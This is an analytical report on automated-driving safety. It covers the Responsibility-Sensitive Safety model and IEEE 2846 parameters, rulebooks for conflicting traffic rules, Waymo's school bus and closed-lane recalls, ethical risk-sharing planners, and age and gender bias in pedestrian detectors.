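The leader's maximum braking involves a similar choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a high value covers more of what real drivers do but makes the car extremely defensive. With an infinite value, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the 16.5 m gap would grow to 30.6 m. The value also limits what the leader may do. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid hitting a child and a follower that obeyed the rules hits it from behind, the leader is responsible under the model.

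The fourth rule depends just as much on its parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly cross its path. Mobileye's plain-language guide, *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a crowded school drop-off zone, where people drive more cautiously because children are unpredictable. Both cases fit the rule, but with different assumed limits on how fast a hidden pedestrian could move toward the road. If the limit is zero, the car need not slow down beside parked cars.

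Whoever sets the formula's parameters therefore decides how much caution drivers owe one another, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them.

### What the proof guarantees

The proof works by induction. Two cars can collide only in a dangerous situation. Just before the situation became dangerous, the distance between them was still safe, and a safe distance is defined as one from which proper responses will prevent a crash. The cars then either return to a safe distance or stop, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous situation. A car can check each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest resulting limit, because the proper responses never conflict.

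It follows that no collisions occur if all road users obey the rules, a result the RSS paper calls "utopia". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for lengthwise motion with KeYmaera X, software that checks proofs about moving systems.

The guarantee for a single car among ordinary drivers is weaker. The car will not rear-end the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B. Others can still hit it, and on a busy highway it may have no room to avoid them. It can also crash without either party being responsible. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the car behind may be unable to stop. It was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front.

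*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, explains that the approach is appealing because it reduces a question about the future to a condition on current positions and speeds, which a car can check immediately. This reduction requires assumptions about other road users. The proof also assumes that the car has measured those positions and speeds correctly and that its brakes perform as the formula requires.

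### IEEE 2846 and its missing values

In April 2022, IEEE, the engineers' association behind IEEE 7000, published IEEE 2846, a standard for such assumptions (IEEE, 2022). It applies to any safety model, not only RSS. For a set of common situations, it lists the properties of other road users for which developers must assume a limit. When a car follows another vehicle, for instance, developers must assume a maximum for that vehicle's braking, which is B in the formula. For a pedestrian near a crosswalk, they must assume limits on speed, reaction time and how quickly the person can change direction.

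IEEE's (2022) overview of the standard gives these limits as symbols without values. The assumptions must cover behavior that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition does not specify how rare something must be before a car may ignore it. For maximum pedestrian speed, one of these limits, a literature review by the working group found values from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running. A pedestrian 3 m from the car's path would reach it in 1.7 s at the lower speed and 0.24 s at the higher one.

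Regulators had set very few such values by 2022. The overview cites a German rule that lets a car assume vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that value for B, the gaps in the example grow to 30.7 m and 19.3 m. Researchers can also take values from recordings, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) did for four situations. Recordings can show how often people do something, but someone must still decide how rare a behavior has to be before a car may ignore it.

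Because developers choose their own values, two cars can both follow the standard and still be unsafe together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points this out and adds that the standard contains no procedure for assessing conformity and doesn't prescribe how the developer's own car should behave. Suppose one company's car follows 16.5 m behind another company's car because the first company assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the follower could hit it at up to 21 km/h. The "utopia" result requires everyone to use compatible values.

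The standard is still active. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), the working group published an amendment in May 2026 that covers more situations, including lane changes, and more types of road user. A companion document, IEEE 3321, has given guidance on choosing and validating values since April 2025. The group planned a workshop for July 30, 2026, to consider new projects. Its eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye. In China, an industry alliance went further in 2019 by basing a standard on RSS itself, including its safe distances and proper responses.

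### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Critics object that RSS protects manufacturers from blame rather than people from harm. One of the original paper's examples supports this objection. A pedestrian is waiting at a crosswalk with a red light, and a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian", and if the person steps out when it is too late to stop, the car is not responsible. A careful driver might slow down anyway, particularly for a child.

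In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) wrote that it is a misunderstanding to think RSS is meant to make manufacturers immune to liability. He pointed out that a car must avoid a collision even when it has the right of way, and may cross a solid line to do so. He also challenged critics to find a crash in which RSS assigns blame contrary to common sense. Mobileye had checked 37 types of crash, which cover 99.4% of the 6 million crashes in an American government study, and found none.

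The duty to avoid a crash partly answers the objection, but it applies only once there is danger, so it doesn't make the car slow down before the pedestrian steps out. The crash study is evidence that the model assigns blame sensibly, but it doesn't show how many people would be hurt if cars followed the model.

RSS also forbids a car from avoiding one crash by causing a less severe one. Shashua's reason is that a car cannot judge severity reliably, since the vehicle it chooses to hit might have a baby in the back seat. But the rule would also stop a car from scraping an empty parked vehicle to avoid a child. The German Ethics Commission would require the car to scrape the vehicle, because it puts preventing injury to people ahead of preventing damage to property. Shashua acknowledged that society might want such exceptions and said that Mobileye could add them, with whoever started the chain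 of events responsible for every resulting crash.

More recently, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from its proper response and other road users benefit. For example, a driver might brake too gently because a motorcyclist is close behind, and then bump the car in front at walking pace. Under RSS, the driver is responsible for the bump and gets no credit for sparing the motorcyclist.

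### Caution and the flow of traffic

Strict parameters can also hold up traffic. A lane of 5 m cars driving at 15 m/s can carry about 2,510 cars an hour with 16.5 m gaps, but only about 1,640 with 27.8 m gaps. Other drivers may also move into the longer gaps, which forces the car to drop back again.

Mobileye accepts that safety and efficiency conflict, for example on a street with parked cars, and wants regulators to set the balance by defining "reasonable risk". *Vision Zero* (2019) adds that RSS avoids slowing traffic indiscriminately, whereas lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens travel time by 66%.

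But a single setting may not suit every road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) found that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to guarantee safety without restricting the car too much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had allowed for different parameters on wet or icy roads, but the car must then know which conditions apply. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes parameters fixed at design time as either unsafe or overly conservative. It cites studies in which values based on average human driving were too lax for bad conditions and could be inefficient in good ones.

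Researchers have therefore tried to make the parameters adapt. *VLM-CASE* adjusts safety distances to the surroundings using an AI model that interprets images and text. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic, infers braking and acceleration limits from the recorded movements of nearby road users. Both approaches could reduce needless caution, but the proof would depend on the accuracy of those estimates. Software would also make part of a choice that RSS was meant to leave to regulators.

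Whether the caution in RSS is useful also depends on what the distances are for. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test situations, treats that caution as desirable for safety guarantees but a hindrance when looking for situations that a car can only just survive. In the example, a follower needs a gap of only 7.5 m if it holds its speed for half a second and then brakes as hard as the leader. The stricter version of the rule requires 27.8 m, so a car that breaks it can still be far from crashing.

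Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the original authors, changed the emphasis in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024). They proposed that a system should fail no more often than human drivers do and should also eliminate unreasonable risk. They asked the provider to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Disclosure lets others dispute the line, but if nothing more is required, the company still chooses its own parameters.

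### When the car misperceives

The guarantee fails if the car does not know what is around it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which the perception software misses the vehicle ahead and nothing can guarantee that the car won't hit it. IEEE 2846 doesn't help here, because perception and prediction errors are outside its scope, according to *WG*, the IEEE working group's page.

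Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed redundancy. Three subsystems based on different technologies each classify the situation as dangerous or safe, and the system follows the majority. If each subsystem misses a danger at most about once in 77,000 hours, raises a false alarm no more often than that, and fails independently of the others, the majority will be wrong at most about once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each subsystem for around 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole system for a billion.

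The reduction in test driving depends on the subsystems failing independently. If two subsystems failed together 100 times as often as chance would predict, the limit would rise to one error in 10 million hours. Fog, for example, affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The paper argues that the two tend to make different mistakes, since a camera misses objects in bad weather while lidar detects objects that aren't there. This is plausible, but confirming it directly would require measuring how often the subsystems fail together. Such failures should be so rare that measuring them would take about as much driving as the method was meant to save.

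Mobileye's driverless service won't provide that much evidence soon. CTech reported in June 2026 that the company plans to deploy about 100 vehicles in an American city in 2027, after several delays. If each vehicle drove ten hours a day, the fleet would need about 2,700 years to drive a billion hours.

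## Traffic law and its exceptions for cyclists, school buses and road closures

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets a car cross a solid line to avoid a collision. Most people would accept this, because they expect drivers to obey the law except where safety requires otherwise. To write software that meets this expectation, developers have to decide what counts as a safety reason and which rule takes priority when two conflict.

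### A cyclist on a road with a solid center line

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed a video to 18 experts on automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry. In the video, an automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, but that lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting to get to.

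Before the video, the experts answered open questions about what a car should consider when planning a maneuver. The researchers sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reasons, such as legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and adapting to local customs. After the video, the researchers asked the experts what everyone on the road would do next and why, and sorted those reasons into the same categories.

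Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Some experts also volunteered an opinion on what the car should do. All but one of these wanted it to cross the line, and they argued that a slow car disrupts traffic and so creates new risks, that a car following closely stresses cyclists, and that passengers would lose patience. The one who wanted it to stay behind was the only participant who specialized in the law on automated vehicles.

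Suryana and colleagues derive an order of priorities from these answers, with safety first. The car may break a traffic rule if following it strictly would undermine safety or other important values, but only within limits and with a justification. Efficiency and comfort also count, usually alongside safety.

The experts agreed that safety mattered most, but they meant different things by it. One thought staying behind the cyclist was safer because it avoided a risky maneuver, while another thought overtaking was safer because it kept traffic moving. Four treated compliance with the law as a moral baseline, but another would let a car depart from the speed limit to match surrounding traffic. Other differences came from their assumptions. One said that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist traveling below 10 mph, and five expected a human driver to take over, although nobody in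 a robotaxi can do so.

The study is better evidence of which reasons developers should consider than of how to rank them. The sample was small, and the researchers did not directly ask what the car should do, so the support for crossing the line comes from participants who chose to comment. The paper also describes one expert both as wanting the car to overtake and as favoring strict rule-following on principle.

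### Ranking rules in a rulebook

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to rank conflicting driving rules. The researchers used it on the cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule scores how badly a possible path violates it, with zero for full compliance. The software compares paths by the highest rule first and uses a lower rule only to break a tie. Even when every path breaks some rule, the software can pick the one with the least serious violation.

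For the cyclist, a simple rulebook might contain three rules:

- *Room*: leave the cyclist at least 1.5 m. The score is the number of meters missing.
- *Line*: do not cross the solid line. The score is the number of seconds spent across it.
- *Progress*: do not delay the trip. The score is the number of seconds lost.

Suppose the car could drive at 40 km/h but is behind a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, and the next place to overtake legally is 1 km ahead. The car has three options.

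| Path | Room | Line | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist for 1 km | 0 | 0 | 90 s |
| Cross the line and leave full room | 0 | 6.5 s | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |

If the developers rank leaving the cyclist enough room first, not crossing the line second and making progress third, the car stays behind the cyclist, because the first rule excludes squeezing past and the second excludes crossing the line. If they swap the last two rules, the progress rule excludes staying behind, so the car crosses the line. If they rank room last, the car squeezes past and leaves the cyclist only 0.8 m.

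Developers make decisions when they define the scores as well as when they rank the rules. With progress ranked above line, the car would cross the line to save a single second. The developers could prevent this by counting only delays of more than 60 seconds. The car would then wait for a legal passing place 500 m ahead, a delay of 45 seconds, but would cross the line if the place were 1 km ahead, because the delay would then exceed 60 seconds. This threshold determines how much delay justifies breaking the law, and a reviewer who looked only at the order of the rules would miss it.

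Putting a rule to minimize collision risk at the top of the ranking causes a similar problem. Overtaking takes about 6.5 seconds, in which the car covers 72 m and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 90 m, so the car needs to see about 160 m of empty road. Even with that view, overtaking carries some risk. If crossing the line raised the chance of a collision from 1.0 to 1.1 in ten million, the rule would keep the car behind the cyclist however long the delay. One expert in the cyclist study warned that a car designed for zero risk might never move. The rule therefore needs a threshold below which the car ignores differences in risk, and somebody has to justify that threshold.

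Censi and colleagues let developers leave some rules unranked relative to each other. They also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. For instance, a company could fix the order of its safety rules everywhere and let local teams decide where to rank a courtesy rule. But if two unranked rules conflict, the rulebook may not rank either path above the other, and the developers need another way to choose.

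Suryana and colleagues are skeptical of fixed rankings because their experts let the situation determine whether safety or legality mattered more. Developers can build some of this flexibility into the scores, as with the 60 seconds, but only for situations they foresee. But a cyclist or regulator can dispute a written ranking before the car is on the road, which is harder to do with a judgment the software makes case by case.

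### Writing traffic rules in temporal logic

Traffic laws are often too imprecise for a rulebook, which needs rules that can be scored. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call them "fuzzy and not well defined". They studied the law for dual carriageways, translated some of its rules into temporal logic and evaluated the result on a public dataset. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so it can describe the order in which things must happen.

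The researchers used linear temporal logic, which has no way to specify how long something may take. *TR2MTL* (2024) therefore uses metric temporal logic, which adds time limits, and has a language model translate the rules that earlier researchers had formalized by hand. In this logic, a rule that lets the car cross the line to pass a cyclist might read:

always (crossingLine → slowCyclistAhead and oppositeLaneClear and eventually within 8 seconds inOwnLane)

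A program can check a recorded drive or a planned path against this rule. To write the rule, developers must also decide what a statute can leave to a driver's judgment, such as how slow the cyclist must be and how much of the opposite lane must be clear.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formalized rules to find conflicts, much as the checker for SLEEC rules does. The combined formula does not determine which of two conflicting rules should override the other, so developers could define each rule in temporal logic and rank the rules in a rulebook. Researchers have also begun to formalize exceptions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, cites a 2023 method for checking compliance with traffic rules that have exceptions.

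### California's exception for safety

California's regulations require manufacturers to certify that the driverless cars they want to deploy there are designed to obey the state's vehicle code and local traffic rules. The regulations make a general exception for cases where breaking a rule is necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer.

This is narrower than the principle from the cyclist study. Getting a passenger to a meeting on time or lowering emissions would not justify crossing the double yellow line. The argument that a slow car provokes other drivers into taking risks might justify it, but the manufacturer would need evidence. The clause does not specify how much safer a departure must make people, or whether it may protect the occupants by putting somebody else at greater risk. The manufacturer is the first to answer both questions, when it designs the software and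 signs the certificate.

Officials can also make exceptions on the spot. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the department's draft rules, describes emergency detours for automated heavy trucks. The highway patrol or transportation officials may send a truck along a route that would otherwise be illegal for a vehicle of its size. The software then has to recognize who may override a rule, but it doesn't have to judge whether the override is safe.

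Since 2026, California has also allowed driverless cars to receive citations and emergency officials to direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### Stopped school buses

Software that breaks a traffic rule without good reason may do so from at least three causes. The developers may have left the rule out, the car may have failed to perceive the situation the rule covers, or the software may have given another rule priority. Each cause needs a different repair. Waymo's recent recalls involve at least the second and third.

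In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and must stay stopped. In temporal logic, the rule is roughly:

always (busSignalsOn → stationary until busSignalsOff)

The school bus rule requires a car to stop and stay stopped, so a test that checks only whether it stops is incomplete. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

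Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes such incidents to software that sometimes prioritized getting out of a school bus's way over stopping for it. The software already had a working rule to stop for school buses, but it also had features to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

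Waymo adds that these features predated the release, but that the behavior appeared only with it. A bad ranking can therefore remain harmless until a change elsewhere in the software makes two rules conflict. Developers who retest only the part they changed are likely to miss the conflict. This also complicates any release process that checks rule compliance, as Waymo's does.

Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison can help estimate the added risk, but it does not justify the behavior if the vehicles are held to the standard of a careful and competent driver.

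By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were traveling to and from school. NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Axios reported that Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

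NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a later violation in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

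This incident had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo described in its recall. The car had stopped, but it left after a human assistant gave it false information. The error was one of perception, although a person made it, so changing the order of the rules would not have helped. Waymo could prevent assistants from releasing the car while the car's sensors detect a stop arm, but a false detection might then leave the car stuck in the road.

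In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it, and part of the period was summer vacation. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

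### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars did not recognize freeway ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

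If the first reason is correct, the cars entered closed lanes to avoid hazards, as people expect a good driver to do. A rulebook that ranked "avoid hazards" above "stay out of closed lanes" might look sensible to a reviewer, but people may be working in a closed lane. The exception protects people only if the software compares the hazard with the risk of entering the lane.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and developed a software update that addressed both possible causes. The update made the car better at recognizing construction zones and at prioritizing them over other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one, which reduces the danger whatever the reason for entering. Freeway trips resumed from June 25.

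The update did not solve the problem. Recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car drove briefly onto the shoulder, apparently trying to pass a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

The traffic break is the case most likely to involve a missing rule. It has no cones or closure signs, so software without a specific rule might treat the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, even if it detected them perfectly. But a car that had the rule and failed to recognize the patrol cars could behave the same way, and the news reports don't give a cause.

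On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the Department of Motor Vehicles called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second such halt in California in 2026.

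Later that month Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and had no software remedy by the end of November. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic, and Waymo had finished updating the software for it on November 6. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Like a bus's stop signal, an officer's instruction to stop applies until the officer changes it, even if the car can no longer see the officer. The car may have failed because of a perception problem or because it lacked a rule about how long an instruction lasts.

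California will lift its freeway restriction once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Track tests could help show whether a new update addresses the right cause. Engineers could close a lane with cones and send the car toward it on an otherwise empty road. If the car enters the lane, it either failed to recognize the closure or has no effective rule against entering, and engineers should be able to tell which from its logs. If it stays out, they could repeat the test with a stalled truck in the open lane. If the car enters the closed lane only when the truck is there, it recognized the closure but gave it too low a priority.

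## Sharing risk fairly among road users

A car that enters a closed lane to avoid a hazard protects its passengers by endangering the people working there. Legal maneuvers also shift risk between people. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room drives closer to oncoming traffic. People expect drivers to distribute such risks fairly, but they disagree about what is fair.

Suppose automated cars replace human drivers in a region, and total road deaths fall from 80 to 50 a year while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. This result meets the requirement for a positive risk balance, which is only that total harm falls, because 30 fewer people die each year. But it violates a rule that no group may end up worse off, because 10 more pedestrians die.

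Deaths among everyone else have fallen from 60 to 20, and most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so many of them would be safer overall. But somebody who walks everywhere gets the added danger and little of the benefit. The group rule protects that person, but if a regulator kept the cars off the road for a year to fix the problem, 30 more people would die that year.

The result of the group rule also depends on how road users are grouped. The cars would have passed if total pedestrian deaths had stayed at 20, even if deaths among child pedestrians had doubled from 2 to 4. The British draft principle on disproportionate risk does not specify which groups to use.

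### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Yearly totals result from millions of small decisions about where to drive, so some researchers try to make each decision fair. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes planning software that takes this approach. At every time step, the software generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, then chooses the path with the lowest cost-function value from the best level available.

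Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1. The researchers fitted it to American crash records, using the probability of a serious injury as their scale:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

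The constants come from the crash data, and c_area depends on where the vehicle is hit. People inside and outside vehicles have separate versions of the formula. Δv is the effective collision speed, which for road user A in a collision with B is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h, Δv is 34 km/h for the pedestrian and less than 2 km/h for the car. Age, gender and quality of life were deliberately left out.

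The risks then enter a cost function with four terms:

- *Total risk*: the average of all road users' risks.
- *Equality*: the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- *The worst-off*: the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. An exponent γ of at least 1 reduces the size of the term.
- *Responsibility*: a discount on the risk to people who helped create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

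Developers choose the weights, and the planner normally adds costs for delay and discomfort.

The responsibility term is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. It also assigns motor vehicles a small responsibility based on their mass. A child who runs out between parked cars may have broken a traffic rule, in which case the planner would give less weight to the child's safety. Most people would excuse the child, but a planner that ignores age can't make that allowance. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape a pursuer.

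As printed, the formula could even reward the car for endangering someone, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility discount. With three road users, each person's risk R adds R/3 to the cost. If one of them is half responsible, the discount is R/2, so raising that person's risk lowers the combined cost of the two terms. The researchers say their choice of weight prevents this, so the missing division may be a mistake. Their tests could not have revealed it, because the tests left out the responsibility term.

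The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above this limit only if no path below it exists. In one of the paper's examples, the car stays behind cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the limit. When no valid path remains, the planner ignores delay and comfort and considers only risk.

The researchers did not give the limit a value. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, from the same university, approaches the question through risk-benefit analysis, which regulators already use to approve medicines. A limit on the risk of each maneuver, whatever its value, does not limit a person's total risk over a year. If a person were exposed to 50 maneuvers a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury, their risk over a year would be nearly 2%.

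### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose the car has to pass a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. It can pass close to the cyclist or swing wide, toward the other car. Hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist harm of 0.6 and the car's only passenger almost none. Hitting the other car would cause the passenger and the other driver harm of 0.2 each.

On the close path, the car has a 0.2% chance of hitting the cyclist. On the wide path, that chance is 0.05%, but the car has a 0.25% chance of hitting the other car. (These probabilities are far higher than in normal traffic, to keep the numbers readable.)

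| Risk per 10,000 | Close path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 3 |
| Passenger | 0 | 5 |
| Other driver | 0 | 5 |
| Average risk | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Average difference between two people | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Cost if only total risk counts | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Cost if total risk and equality have equal weight | 12.0 | 5.7 |

The car passes close to the cyclist if only total risk counts, but swings wide if equality has at least a twentieth of the weight of total risk.

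The term for the worst-off does not distinguish between the two paths, because the greatest possible harm is 0.6 on both. It excludes probability, although the cyclist is four times as likely to suffer that harm on the close path. Because of this exclusion, the term can also be much larger than the others. Without the exponent, it would be 1,500 times the average risk on the close path, so equal weights do not give the principles equal influence.

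The equality term has a different flaw because it can lead the planner to choose a path that is worse for everyone. With a weight of 1.2, the planner would choose a path that exposes all three people to a risk of 13 over the close path, which is safer for each of them, including the cyclist. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. Developers can avoid the problem by first discarding any path that is worse for everyone than another available path.

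### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The other simulated road users did not react to the car.

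In a comparison of the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner posed much less risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Those two groups still faced higher risks than people in vehicles because a collision harms them more. An EU expert group had asked for a similar level of protection for them, and the ethical planner came closer to this than the selfish one but did not achieve it.

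In the crashes that occurred in simulation, total harm to people outside the car was about the same under both planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The clearest improvement was therefore in the risk that the planner itself estimated.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula and the first three terms to train a driving agent by trial and error. They tested it on 75 recorded scenarios not used in training. Under the strictest risk limit, the average risk to others was 0.071 for the ethical agent, 0.099 for a selfish one and 0.398 for one trained without any risk cost. The ethical agent also faced less risk itself than the selfish one, at 0.029 compared with 0.041.

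This suggests that a car can consider others without adding risk for its passengers, but the result was not consistent. Under the loosest limit, the selfish version faced less risk than the ethical one. A simpler agent posed more risk to others after ethical training than after selfish training, so the learning method mattered as well as the ethical terms. The risk calculation also used the recorded future movements of pedestrians and cyclists, with some noise added, whereas a car on the road would have to predict them.

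In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between the risk to the automated vehicle and the risk to others in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on a highway. Compared with a planner that minimized only the risk to its own vehicle, one that also counted the risk to others increased its own vehicle's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that counted only the risk to others did worst overall because it put its own vehicle in so much danger.

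Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the earlier planner for estimating risk only from the car's perspective. A driver with the automated car in a blind spot cannot anticipate what it will do, even if the car can predict that driver's movements perfectly. In one of their merging scenarios, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they could not. They also incorrectly claim that the earlier planner ignores differences in how severely a collision affects each side, but its harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values. Their point about blind spots is still valid, although they had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of it barely exist.

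All three studies evaluated planners largely by the same kind of risk estimate that the planners had minimized. They show that software can redistribute estimated risk, but they do not yet show that fewer cyclists would be injured.

### People the car does not see

Even a planner with perfect weights cannot protect someone the car has not detected, because its calculation leaves out that person's risk. A car can therefore also treat people unfairly by detecting some less reliably than others.

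In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images from Europe and the United States. They labeled pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and used existing skin tone labels for the American images. The table gives the average share of pedestrians that the detectors missed.

| Group | Overall | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
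| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Detectors missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. This evidence is strong, even though the images contained only 591 children. A likely reason is that children take up less of the image. Detectors missed women more often than men mainly at night.

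The evidence on skin tone is mixed. The average difference was not statistically significant, and the three detectors with a significant difference missed people with lighter skin more often. However, only 789 of the labeled pedestrians had darker skin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which detection was 2.8% less precise for people with darker skin in low light.

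A fairness requirement should limit the miss rate for each group as well as the gap between groups, because a detector with a smaller gap can still miss more people in the disadvantaged group. The detector CSP had the smallest gap in miss rate between adults and children, at 12.7 percentage points, but missed half of the children. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of the children but had a gap of 20.8 points, so a rule that required only the smallest gap would select CSP.

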